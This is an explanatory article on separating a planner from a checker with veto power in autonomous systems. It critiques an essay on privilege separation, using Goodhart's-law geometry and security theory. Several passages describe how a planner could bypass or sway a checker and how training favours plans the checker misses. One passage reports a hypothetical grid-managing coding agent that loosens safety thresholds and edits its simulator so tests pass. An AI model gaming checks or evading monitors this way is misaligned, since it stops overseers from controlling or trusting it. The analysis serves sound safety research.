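# Separating a planner from a checker with veto power: the computational privilege argument and its limits

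## What the planner, the checker and the veto are

An autonomous machine must find actions that advance its goal and avoid actions its designers have ruled out. Engineers can give both jobs to one component or split them between two. In the split design, a *planner* searches for actions or whole plans that serve the goal and proposes them, and a *checker* judges each proposal against rules and may block it. This power to block is called a *veto*, and it does not let the checker choose the goal. An *executor* carries out whatever the checker passes, and a *fallback* determines what the machine does after a block, such as stopping, holding still or handing control to a simpler program.

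These designs have several names. Control engineers call them safety filters. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, call them shields, and some writers on robot ethics call them governors. Kunnas's essay *The Privilege Separation Principle for AI Safety* adds the term *computational privilege* for run-time enforcement authority that no optimisation in the other components can get around.

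### One cycle at the kerb

Pavement robots that carry parcels have to cross roads. *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017) describes one with long-range radars on both sides and a classifier that learned from human-labelled data to predict when crossing is safe. A similar robot could have a separate planner and checker. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the road is 7 metres wide and the robot rolls at 1 metre per second, so it needs 7 seconds to cross. The checker's only rule is that no vehicle may be due at the crossing point within 9 seconds.

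The cycle starts with the planner, which reads the map, the robot's position, the delivery deadline and the camera image. It compares a few options, such as crossing here at once, waiting, or driving 200 metres to a zebra crossing. Crossing at once scores best, so the planner sends that proposal on with a route, a speed and a start time.

The checker reads the proposal and some evidence of its own, here the side radar. If it relied on the planner's report that the road is clear, it would repeat any mistake in that report. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018) gives the everyday example of adults teaching children to wait for the green light and then look both ways, because the light does not by itself make a junction safe. The radar detects a car 60 metres away, approaching at 12 metres per second. The car is due in 5 seconds, so the checker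 blocks the proposal.

The executor acts only on proposals that the checker has passed, so it does not carry out this one, and the fallback holds the robot at the kerb. The planner receives notice of the block and can propose another plan, which the checker then reviews. If the car had been at a distance of 120 metres, and so 10 seconds away, the checker would have passed the plan unchanged.

The checker's approval is valid only briefly, because a road that was clear during the check may no longer be. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes one remedy, which is to give each batch of proposed actions an expiry time and withhold any expired batch until it passes a new check.

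### Penalty, advice, veto, takeover

People call at least four different arrangements a safety mechanism. They come apart when the planner's search favours an action that a rule forbids.

With a penalty, the designers write the rule into the planner's own score. Suppose a punctual delivery earns 60 points and crossing in front of a car loses 50. Crossing still nets 10 points and waiting nets none, so the planner crosses. Even if the penalty is raised to 500, a planner that puts the chance of a conflict at 5 per cent will still cross, because the expected penalty is only 25 points. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such penalties from blocking at run time because an agent penalised for unsafe actions in training may still choose one afterwards.

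When the checker only gives advice, it makes a separate judgement but the planner still decides. The checker works out that a car is due in 5 seconds and sends this to the planner, whose search may give it a lot of weight or very little. On a block diagram this can look the same as a veto, with two boxes and an arrow between them. It is a veto only if the wheels don't respond directly to the planner.

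With a veto, the executor cannot carry out an action without the checker's pass. The checker can also rule out actions before the planner chooses, which Könighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding. The shield lists the safe actions, and the learning program picks from the list. The list amounts to a veto only if the system cannot execute any other action; otherwise it is advisory.

A component that can take over control also supplies its own action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. Some filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. This leaves the planner the most freedom, but the motion can turn jerky if the planner keeps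 steering back to that edge. Others compute the safe command closest to the proposed one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines the two approaches for robots in a competitive game. An action that satisfies the safety constraint passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter searches for the nearest action that satisfies it, and uses the fallback if it finds none. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same three parts to guardrails for generative AI agents.

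At the kerb, a veto and a takeover hardly differ, because the robot can safely stand still. They differ more halfway across the road, where a checker that blocks "keep going" leaves the robot in the traffic lane and something has to choose between forward and back. A veto on a machine that cannot safely freeze therefore needs a fallback with some driving skill, which does part of what a takeover would do. The distinction still matters because the two fail differently. A faulty veto can pass a bad plan or block a good one, whereas a faulty takeover can also steer the robot into the path of a car that the planner would have avoided.

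### Misses and false alarms

A checker *misses* when it lets a harmful plan through, and it raises a *false alarm* when it blocks a harmless one. Its miss rate is the share of harmful plans it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless plans it blocks.

The 9-second rule produces both misses and false alarms. It misses when a car is 95 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second and accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared. At its current speed the car would arrive in 9.5 seconds, so the checker passes the crossing, but the car arrives after about 6.4 seconds, while the robot is still in the road. The rule gives a false alarm when a car is 96 metres away and travelling at a steady 12 metres per second. The car will arrive in 8 seconds, so the checker blocks the crossing, although the robot would have been clear with a second to spare.

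Extending the rule to 12 seconds stops the robot from crossing in front of the accelerating car. It also stops the robot for every steady car due in 9 to 12 seconds, even though those are harmless. On a road where a vehicle passes every 10 seconds, the robot would never cross. Harmful and harmless plans overlap on the quantity the checker measures, and within that overlap the designer can block more harmful plans only by blocking more harmless ones too.

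Some invented counts show how this feels in operation. Say the planner proposes 1,000 crossings, of which 50 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful plans passed (of 50) | Miss rate | Harmless plans blocked (of 950) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 5 | 10% | 95 | 10% |
| 12 seconds | 1 | 2% | 285 | 30% |

Under the 9-second rule the two rates are equal, but about two thirds of the robot's stops (95 of 140) are false alarms because most proposals were harmless. An operator who sees no reason for most of the stops will be tempted to loosen the rule.

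Shields also have an adjustable threshold. In the probabilistic version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield computes the probability that an action leads to a safety violation and blocks the action if that probability exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the shield more permissive, and lowering it makes the shield more restrictive. A stricter version assumes that the environment will always respond in the worst possible way. In their example, a delivery drone flies north past a building in a wind that may push it sideways. The worst-case shield forbids the move however rare the gust, which lets it offer an absolute guarantee of safety relative to its model of the world. It cannot protect against a danger that the model leaves out.

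Since every checker has such a line, comparing two checkers at a single setting can mislead. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared three filter rules that looked markedly different at small fixed safety margins. When each rule was run across its own range of margins, the trade-offs between safety and task success were similar. A margin that suited one payload could need retuning for another.

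The checker has to trade misses against false alarms only while its evidence stays the same. *Safe Road-Crossing by Autonomous Wheelchairs* (2024) assumes that pedestrians judge an approaching vehicle by its distance, speed and acceleration. A checker that also measured acceleration would catch the car that is speeding up without any change to the 9 seconds, so it would have fewer misses with few or no extra false alarms.

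### From Arkin's governor to GRACE

In agent design, an early and explicit version came from Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. MountainRunner's blog post *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) quotes the abstract of a report in which Arkin recommended several ways to keep armed robots within the laws of war. These included suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot had generated it and building the constraints into the behaviour from the start.

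Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, then built a prototype of the suppressing component, which they named after the governor James Watt used to keep the steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It tests the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any applies. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless it finds an obligation in the mission's rules of engagement that calls for force.

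The demonstration used a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the violated constraint to the planning component. In the other, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied and an obligation did, and the governor itself searched through weapons and release points. It selected a combination that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Here the governor went beyond vetoing and chose how to carry out the attack.

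The designers chose two scenarios with hypothetical weapon data, which show that the logic runs but do not measure its miss rate. The design also assumes that the robot can accurately tell combatants from civilians, and checking its actions against the rules cannot correct an error in that judgment. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the architecture. In an interview with Robohub, he described a civilian system derived from it, an "intervening" governor for robots that assist a patient and a caregiver.

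A current design divides the checker itself in two. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to agents that compress goal-seeking and moral constraints into one opaque decision function, because nobody can then inspect, contest or verify the constraints separately. Their architecture, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), has three modules that act in order on an observation *o*:

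- permitted types = Moral Module(*o*)
- proposed action = Decision-Making Module(permitted types, *o*)
- final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, *o*)

The Moral Module derives which broad types of action are permissible, such as "protect this patient's data". It does this by explicit logic from rules that link facts to the actions they favour, with priorities to settle some of the conflicts between rules. The Decision-Making Module is the planner. It contains the original agent, which can be of almost any design, and picks a concrete step that serves the goal within the permitted types. The Guard compares that step with the permitted types and can block it, send the decision back or suggest an alternative. A Moral Advisor, such as a person or a committee, is outside all three and corrects the rules case by case.

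Jahn and colleagues use the example of an AI therapy assistant, without endorsing such a product. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The only rule that applies protects private data, including the patient's location, so the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the Moral Module adds a rule to that effect with priority over privacy. Next, the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with the rule to follow a patient's express wishes, and neither rule has priority. Both types of action stay on the permitted list, so the choice falls to the Decision-Making Module, which is the planner. This is awkward because the design is meant to keep moral judgement out of the planner, and it will happen again wherever the rules don't settle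 what to do. If the planner decides to report and proposes a phone call, the Guard checks the number and may reject one that does not belong to an emergency service.

GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one using reinforcement learning and one using a language model. Jahn and colleagues still have to measure how reliably the full system follows its rules and how much it reduces performance.

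### Two questions for the designer

Drawing the boxes apart does not settle whether the checker's verdict binds. A designer has to answer two questions about any such system.

The planner may be able to get around the checker. For example, the delivery robot may have a port through which technicians drive it by hand. If the planner can write to that port, it can turn the wheels without sending the checker a proposal. In computer security, a component that cannot be bypassed in this way has long been called a reference monitor.

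The planner can sometimes change what the checker concludes. GRACE openly allows this within limits, since the agent may in principle contest a rule but the Moral Advisor has the final word. The planner might also influence the checker less visibly, for example by maintaining the map that gives the checker the width of the road. Or it might choose where the robot waits, and a spot behind a parked lorry hides the oncoming car from the radar.

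## The argument for a privileged checker, and what it proves

A checker that the planner can neither get around nor sway takes effort to build. Designers have a cheaper option, a penalty in the planner's reward. *The Privilege Separation Principle for AI Safety* is an argument for making the effort. Kunnas self-published the essay, developed it with AI assistance and notes that it has had no outside peer review. Its reasoning runs as follows:

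1. A constraint in the reward becomes one more thing to optimise against. Under enough pressure, the planner finds ways to collect the reward while breaking the constraint.
2. The planner cannot optimise against a checker that stands outside the optimisation. Such a checker answers only "allow" or "halt", runs as a separate process or model, and takes no updates from the planner's training.
3. Designers should therefore put constraints in a checker with computational privilege.
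4. A more capable planner optimises harder, which erodes constraints in the reward and leaves the checker's constraints intact. The checker's advantage therefore grows with the planner's capability.

Kunnas limits the argument to learned, goal-directed systems that face strong optimisation pressure where mistakes have serious consequences. In experiments with language models, a weaker trusted monitor made a stronger model's work much safer, which lends the argument general support.

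Kunnas bases both the first premise and the prediction about capability on a mathematical result from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Kunnas credits the paper to "Skalse, Hutter, et al.", but Joar Skalse is the last of its six authors and none is named Hutter. The essay also misstates the proposition it relies on most.

### Steepest ascent through the space of policies

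Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski and colleagues study the law in Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in state *s* takes action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

Every policy has an *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

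η(*s*, *a*) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*)

The discount factor γ sets how fast later visits lose weight. The policy's expected total reward is then the weighted sum Σ η(*s*, *a*) · *R*(*s*, *a*) over all state-action pairs.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid like a pyramid but usually in many more than three dimensions. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state. The best policies for a given reward are the points farthest in the direction of that reward. They form a face of the polytope, as *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) sets out, and that face is often a single corner.

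The delivery robot is a case small enough to work by hand, again with invented numbers. Suppose that on each delivery it chooses once between staying at the kerb, using the zebra crossing and cutting through a school playground. The proxy reward measures punctuality and gives these options 0, 8 and 10 points. The true reward also counts the children's safety and gives the same options 0, 10 and 8. With a single choice, the occupancy measure is the share of deliveries on which the robot takes each option, and the polytope is a triangle.

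*Steepest ascent* always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Starting from equal shares, it takes two straight legs.

| Point on the path | Stay | Zebra | Playground | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

On the first leg, the robot gives up waiting at the kerb, which is the worst option under both rewards, so both rewards rise. At the edge of the triangle, it no longer waits at all. It can then raise the proxy further only by swapping the zebra crossing for the playground, which lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues call this rise and subsequent fall in the true reward Goodharting.

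Their Proposition 3 states that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg to the next. In the triangle, it drops from about 7.5 to about 1.4. The proposition does not involve the true reward. Kunnas presents the proposition as proof that Goodharting becomes steadily more likely as optimisation pressure rises.

Karwowski and colleagues invite this reading by drawing much the same conclusion in their informal explanation. When the path meets a boundary, the true reward starts to fall only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In the triangle, these angles are about 22 and 11 degrees, so the true reward falls. They argue that the second angle gets smaller as the path continues, so a fall becomes more likely.

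Deriving a likelihood from the proposition requires an assumption about which true rewards are probable. If every true reward at a given angle from the proxy is equally likely, the chance that the next leg lowers the true reward grows as the proxy's gain shrinks. But for a particular pair of rewards, the true reward may keep rising until the end.

Proposition 2 in the paper contradicts Kunnas's stronger claim that even "correct" proxy rewards produce systematic misalignment. It shows that two rewards at an angle of zero rank every policy the same way, so a planner that maximises one also maximises the other.

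### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, random transition tables and branching trees. For each world they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions, making ten proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to distant from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. More distant proxies tended to produce larger falls.

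Harm in about a fifth of cases is common enough to worry a designer, but it is far from the "geometric inevitability" in Kunnas's essay. The figure also depends on the chosen mix of worlds and proxies. Because the rewards were random, none of the experiments tested the case that the first premise describes, in which a goal conflicts with a penalty for breaking a rule.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a remedy that uses no checker. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, the optimiser stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (as measured within the polytope). That threshold is about 2.8 in the playground example. The first leg gains 7.5 and the second only 1.4, so the optimiser stops at the edge, where the true reward is 8.9. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall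 in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it stops when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, and most of them would have kept rising.

Later work adds further conditions to the effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. When the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are much more common, and measure and goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest measured scores. Picking the top scorer then mostly selects for a large error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Whether harder optimisation does damage therefore depends on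 the kind of error in the proxy, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

Optimisation can also be wasted without doing harm. *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 paper on legal reasoning models, reports a training run in which the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed flat near zero.

### A ban picks out a face of the polytope

The same geometry shows what a veto does. Two sets of conditions define the polytope of policies. The first is a flow equation for each state, which requires visits to the state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The second is that no frequency can be negative:

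η(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every *s* and *a*

Suppose that a perfect checker forbids action *a* in state *s*. The permitted policies are then those for which the frequency η(*s*, *a*) is zero. Every point of the polytope satisfies η(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0, and the points where this inequality becomes an equality form a face, by definition. A second ban picks out another face, and the policies that obey both bans form the intersection of the two faces, which is also a face. If the bans leave no action in a state that the agent cannot avoid, the intersection is empty and the designer has to supply a fallback.

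Work on related problems is consistent with this. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that the polytope of occupancy measures has the same arrangement of faces as the simpler polytope of action probabilities if every policy reaches every state. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) restricts an agent's first action to a menu, and the permitted policies again form a polytope under flow and non-negativity conditions.

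The robot could also have a fourth option, crossing in front of a car, with a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −100. Adding this option turns the polytope into a tetrahedron, and an unchecked planner ends at the corner where the robot always crosses. A veto removes that corner and leaves the opposite face, which is the triangle from before. The planner follows the same path across it and ends up in the playground.

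The veto raised the true reward from −100 to 8, but the zebra crossing would have scored 10, and the true reward still falls on the last leg. If the playground had been worth −200, the veto would have made the outcome worse, because the best remaining option under the proxy (what AI safety writers call the nearest unblocked strategy) would have been more harmful than the forbidden one.

The derivation shows that a correct ban holds the planner to one of the polytope's existing walls, where the forbidden pair never occurs at any level of reward. The ban does not bring the proxy closer to the true reward along that wall. Kunnas accepts that Goodharting can continue inside the permitted region, but the essay goes further than the derivation supports when it places the checker "outside" the polytope and infers that a system with a checker stays safe as pressure grows.

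A rule about sequences, such as "do not cross twice within a minute", can be written as a ban on state-action pairs only if the state records the earlier crossing. A rule that caps a frequency, such as "cut through the playground on at most one delivery in a hundred", needs more than such a ban, because it cuts through the polytope and creates a new face.

A sufficiently broad ban can also help with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true reward have a known correlation *r* on the situations a trusted reference policy visits, but may differ without limit elsewhere. They prove that a new policy improves the true reward over the reference policy by at least *r* times the proxy's gain, minus an amount that grows as the new policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's.

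The proof covers only policies that never take an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it. A checker could enforce exactly that condition by blocking all other actions, which is a long list of bans and therefore a face. Even then, the bound may be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing, and the planner cannot take any good action that the reference policy never tried.

### A prohibition compared with a price

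Suppose harmless plan A scores 5 and harmful plan B scores 9. Any penalty above 4 on B makes the planner choose A. If the designers set the penalty at 10, B nets −1. A better planner then finds a version of B that scores 20. This version nets 10, so the planner chooses it, and the designers would have needed a penalty above 15 to prevent that. A correct veto blocks B whatever its score, because the checker's verdict does not depend on the planner's score.

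This advantage does not depend on Proposition 3. It is largest when nobody knows the highest score a harmful plan could reach. If designers can bound the scores, a penalty larger than the greatest possible gain gives the same choice as a veto for any plan that is certain to break the rule. If the violation is uncertain, as in the risky crossing at the kerb, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of a violation.

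An infinite penalty does not solve the problem, because any plan with the slightest chance of a violation then has an expected value of minus infinity. If every plan carries some risk, they all tie and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. A veto that tolerates no risk has a similar problem, since it blocks every plan and leaves the system on its fallback. In practice, the checker's designer sets a threshold for acceptable risk, as designers of probabilistic shields do.

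Much of the argument depends on the word "correct". Suppose the penalty and the veto both use the same detector to recognise B, and a new version of B fools it. The planner then incurs no penalty, and the veto lets the plan through. A veto fixes the failure in which the planner recognises the violation but chooses it anyway because the gain outweighs the penalty. It doesn't improve detection. When the veto blocks B, the planner also ends up 15 points worse off than if B had gone through, so it stands to gain 15 points from a version that the checker fails to recognise.

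### Learning from a yes or a no

Kunnas answers the worry about detection by arguing that the checker is Boolean (it returns one of two values) and therefore not differentiable. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights by following derivatives of its loss. If no derivative passes through the checker, Kunnas argues, the planner cannot learn to exploit it.

This would hold for a planner that learned only by differentiating the checker. Most reinforcement learning does not work that way. In the training of language models from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the policy samples an output, receives a reward and updates. For a single choice among actions, the expected reward is *J* = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. Its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is:

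∇*J* = Σ *r*(*a*) ∇π(*a*) = Σ π(*a*) · *r*(*a*) · ∇log π(*a*)

The learner uses the reward *r*(*a*) only as a number and doesn't have to differentiate it. It can estimate the sum by trying actions and recording the reward for each. Anything that changes the reward changes what the planner learns, whether it is a smooth function, a person pressing a button or a Boolean checker.

Take a planner with three plans, each at a probability of one third. Harmless plan A earns 5. An obvious version of B would earn 9, but the checker always blocks it, so it earns 0. A disguised version of B also scores 9, and the checker misses it. The average reward is 4.67. For a standard softmax policy, which keeps one adjustable preference for each plan, the gradient for a plan is its probability times the difference between its reward and that average:

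| Plan | Checker's verdict | Reward earned | Push on the planner's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | allow | 5 | +0.11 |
| B, obvious | halt | 0 | −1.56 |
| B, disguised | allow | 9 | +1.44 |

Training moves the planner away from the version the checker catches and towards the one it misses. If the checker caught both versions, then by the same arithmetic training would move the planner towards A. The checker's accuracy therefore determines whether training on its verdicts improves the planner.

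Kunnas also specifies that the reward should not include the checker's verdicts. This does not isolate the checker either, because the planner does not earn the points for a delivery when the checker blocks it. To isolate the checker, designers would have to keep the consequences of vetoes out of the planner's training, for instance by freezing the planner's weights before the checker goes into service. If training continues, much depends on how it scores blocked actions, which a separate line of experiments examines.

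A planner with frozen weights can still use the verdicts if it is told about each block and may propose again. Kunnas concedes that how to formalise the "no gradient flow" condition remains an open question. A useful formalisation would have to cover every way a verdict can influence a later proposal.

### Whether the advantage grows with capability

The essay's fourth claim is the most testable. Kunnas proposes to compare two designs, one with constraints in the reward and one with a separate checker, at model sizes of 7, 70 and 700 billion parameters. In the abstract, he predicts a safety gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at the smallest size and 50 to 60 at the largest. Later in the essay, he treats these figures as illustrative and predicts only that the gap increases steadily with size. He lists three results that would refute the claim: a constant gap, reward-based systems that stay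 safe, or checked systems that deteriorate faster.

Kunnas calls the prediction a direct consequence of Proposition 3, but that proposition compares successive legs of one path through one fixed polytope. A larger model can distinguish more situations and take more kinds of action, so it works in a different polytope, which the proposition does not cover. The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues also give the prediction little support. Karwowski and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of states and the size of the fall, and only a faint correlation with the number of actions (about −0.06, with slightly smaller falls where there were more actions).

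Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give better support to half of the prediction. They model an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that lies between two baselines. The upper one is the best that an agent can do with no knowledge of its environment or of its designers' wishes, and the lower one comes from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To keep a capable maximiser above the threshold, the proxy has to carry at least this many bits of information about what the designers want:

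bits ≥ (1 / *p*) · *D*

Here *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the arbitrary-goal baseline. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits. In complex environments *p* can be far smaller. Random behaviour is safe in this model because reaching the disastrous outcomes takes competence. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation, even of a crude proxy, can beat the upper baseline.

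The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only by allowing groups of outcomes with identical values. Real preferences are far more regular than that, so the theorem's bit count is probably too pessimistic. The theorem is still much more relevant than Proposition 3 to why a reward-only design might get worse as capability increases.

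Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who anticipates these moves can forbid both with a penalty or a veto, but they write that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This problem applies to a checker's rules as much as to the terms in a reward.

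Kunnas assumes the other half of the prediction, that the checked system stays stable. Suppose the reward-only design is safe in 80% of trials with a small planner and in 40% with a large one. If the checked design goes from 95% to 90%, the gap widens from 15 points to 50. But a large planner may also be better at finding plans that the checker misses. If the checked design drops to 50%, the gap narrows to 10 points. Kunnas calls a weak checker facing a strong planner the most serious limitation of the approach, but doesn't account for it when deriving the prediction. The proposed test also does not specify whether the checker grows along with the planner, which could affect the result. The prediction is a reasonable guess about checkers whose miss rate stays low against better planners, but no theorem in the essay's sources establishes that the miss rate will stay low.

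### Whether an optimiser can be bound by a norm

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, reaches a similar conclusion about rewards through a philosophical argument that does not depend on how often proxies fail. Sarma holds that a system that only optimises cannot treat a norm as binding. On this account, a system governed by a norm must treat some boundaries as impermissible to cross, whatever it would gain, and must be able to halt when one of them is under threat. An optimiser can do neither, even with more training or scale, because it converts all its values into a single score and always proceeds with the highest-scoring option.

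In Sarma's example, factual accuracy contributes 100 points to a system's reward and user satisfaction contributes 10. The system will sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 points of satisfaction. This is again the problem of a penalty set too low, and it depends on the range of the scores. If satisfaction can never add more than 10 points, the system will never sacrifice accuracy for it.

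Sarma considers the reply that designers could put values in strict order, so that a lower value counts only once the system has dealt with a higher one. Sarma answers that the designers would still have to decide when accuracy is good enough to move on to satisfaction, and that accuracy becomes tradeable at that point. This answer has some force for a quantity that comes in degrees, but much less for a yes-or-no condition, such as the robot's rule against entering the road when a vehicle is due within 9 seconds. The designers made a trade-off when they chose 9 seconds, but the planner cannot change it. A planner that maximises its score over the permitted face of the polytope is fully an optimiser, yet it will not take the forbidden action, however high that action would score.

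Sarma would call such a ban "external management", because the planner avoids an item on a list without recognising what is wrong with it. The same judgement applies to GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues that separates moral reasoning from planning. Sarma takes the need for a separate module as confirmation that the optimiser cannot supply the norm itself. That may be right as a claim about agency. But a designer who wants the robot to stay out of the traffic needs only external control, which works whether or not the planner understands the rule.

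It is also doubtful that the argument describes language models, its main target. It applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every internal step. Training adjusts a language model's weights to raise a reward, but the trained model computes probabilities for the next word and samples from them without using a reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems do not even satisfy the objective they were trained on. Sarma counts the sampling as part of the maximisation, which is a very loose use of the word.

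Sarma also argues that the alarm that halts the system cannot work by inference, because a faulty reasoner would be relying on its own faulty reasoning, and a second monitor would need a third to watch it. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its main program hangs. But the comparison shows only that the alarm should be independent of what it monitors. The robot's checker infers a car's arrival time from its distance and speed, yet it can still stop the robot when the planner has gone wrong. The checker can also be faulty, so a designer tests it and limits what it shares with the planner.

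Sarma's distinction between norms and rules is a stronger objection to a checker. Norms apply to situations that nobody foresaw, and no finite list of rules can replace them, so a checker made of explicit rules will have gaps. By Sarma's reasoning, the obvious remedy, a classifier trained to judge unfamiliar cases, would be another optimiser and no better at capturing the norm than the planner, because training fits it to a numerical objective too.

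## Deciding which rules a veto can enforce

Explicit rules have gaps, and some goals cannot be turned into rules that a veto can enforce. A component that can only block actions can enforce "Never enter the road in front of a car" but not "Deliver every parcel", because blocking actions cannot make a delivery happen. Researchers in computer security and in control engineering have each worked out which rules a veto can enforce.

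### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that follows a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating system file-access controls work this way. The monitor has access to the steps so far and the step about to happen, but not to later steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances.

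Schneider derives three conditions from this. First, the policy must judge each run of the program on its own, since the monitor observes only one run. Second, a run that has broken the policy must stay in breach whatever follows. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a breach pass in the hope that later steps will repair it. Third, every breach must show after a finite number of steps. Write *P*(σ) for "run σ is acceptable", τσ for run τ followed by run σ, and σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of σ. The second and third conditions are then:

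- if *P*(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every σ
- if *P*(σ) is false, then *P*(σ[..*i*]) is false for some *i*

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a *safety property*, and summarise it as "nothing bad ever happens". A *liveness property*, such as "deliver every parcel", is one that any finite run could still go on to satisfy. However late the robot is, it might still deliver, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it under this rule.

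Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because a seller who does nothing breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce.

Secrecy fails the first condition. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which a single run does not show. Monitors that claim to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. Any safety property strict enough to imply secrecy will prevent leaks, as a ban on all actions would, but it also forbids harmless runs.

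By the theorem, a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than 30 seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit were 30 program steps, the monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

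### Rules about sequences

Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton, a device with internal states and rules for moving between them. The automaton for "no sending after reading a file" has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves permanently to "file read" at the first read. It allows a message to be sent only in the "no file read" state.

A checker without this memory has to judge each message in isolation, and a message sent after the read may look just like one sent before it. Suppose a program proposes 100 messages, 30 of them after it has read the file. The memoryless checker can pass them all and miss 30 breaches, or block them all and raise 70 false alarms. One bit of memory, recording whether the program has read the file, prevents both errors.

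Other rules need more. Banning logins for a fixed time after a failure requires a timer. Checking that the system undoes its actions in reverse order after a failure requires a list of those actions, which may grow without limit. Schneider expects the policies of real systems to need only modest storage.

When a planner submits a whole plan, the checker can also see some of the actions intended for later. In *Guardian Angels in the Wild* (2026), a language model writes a complete plan for devices such as insulin pumps and self-driving cars, and a validator checks it before any of it runs. Such a checker could reject a plan to take a customer's money without delivering the goods, but it could not guarantee delivery, because execution might stop after the payment.

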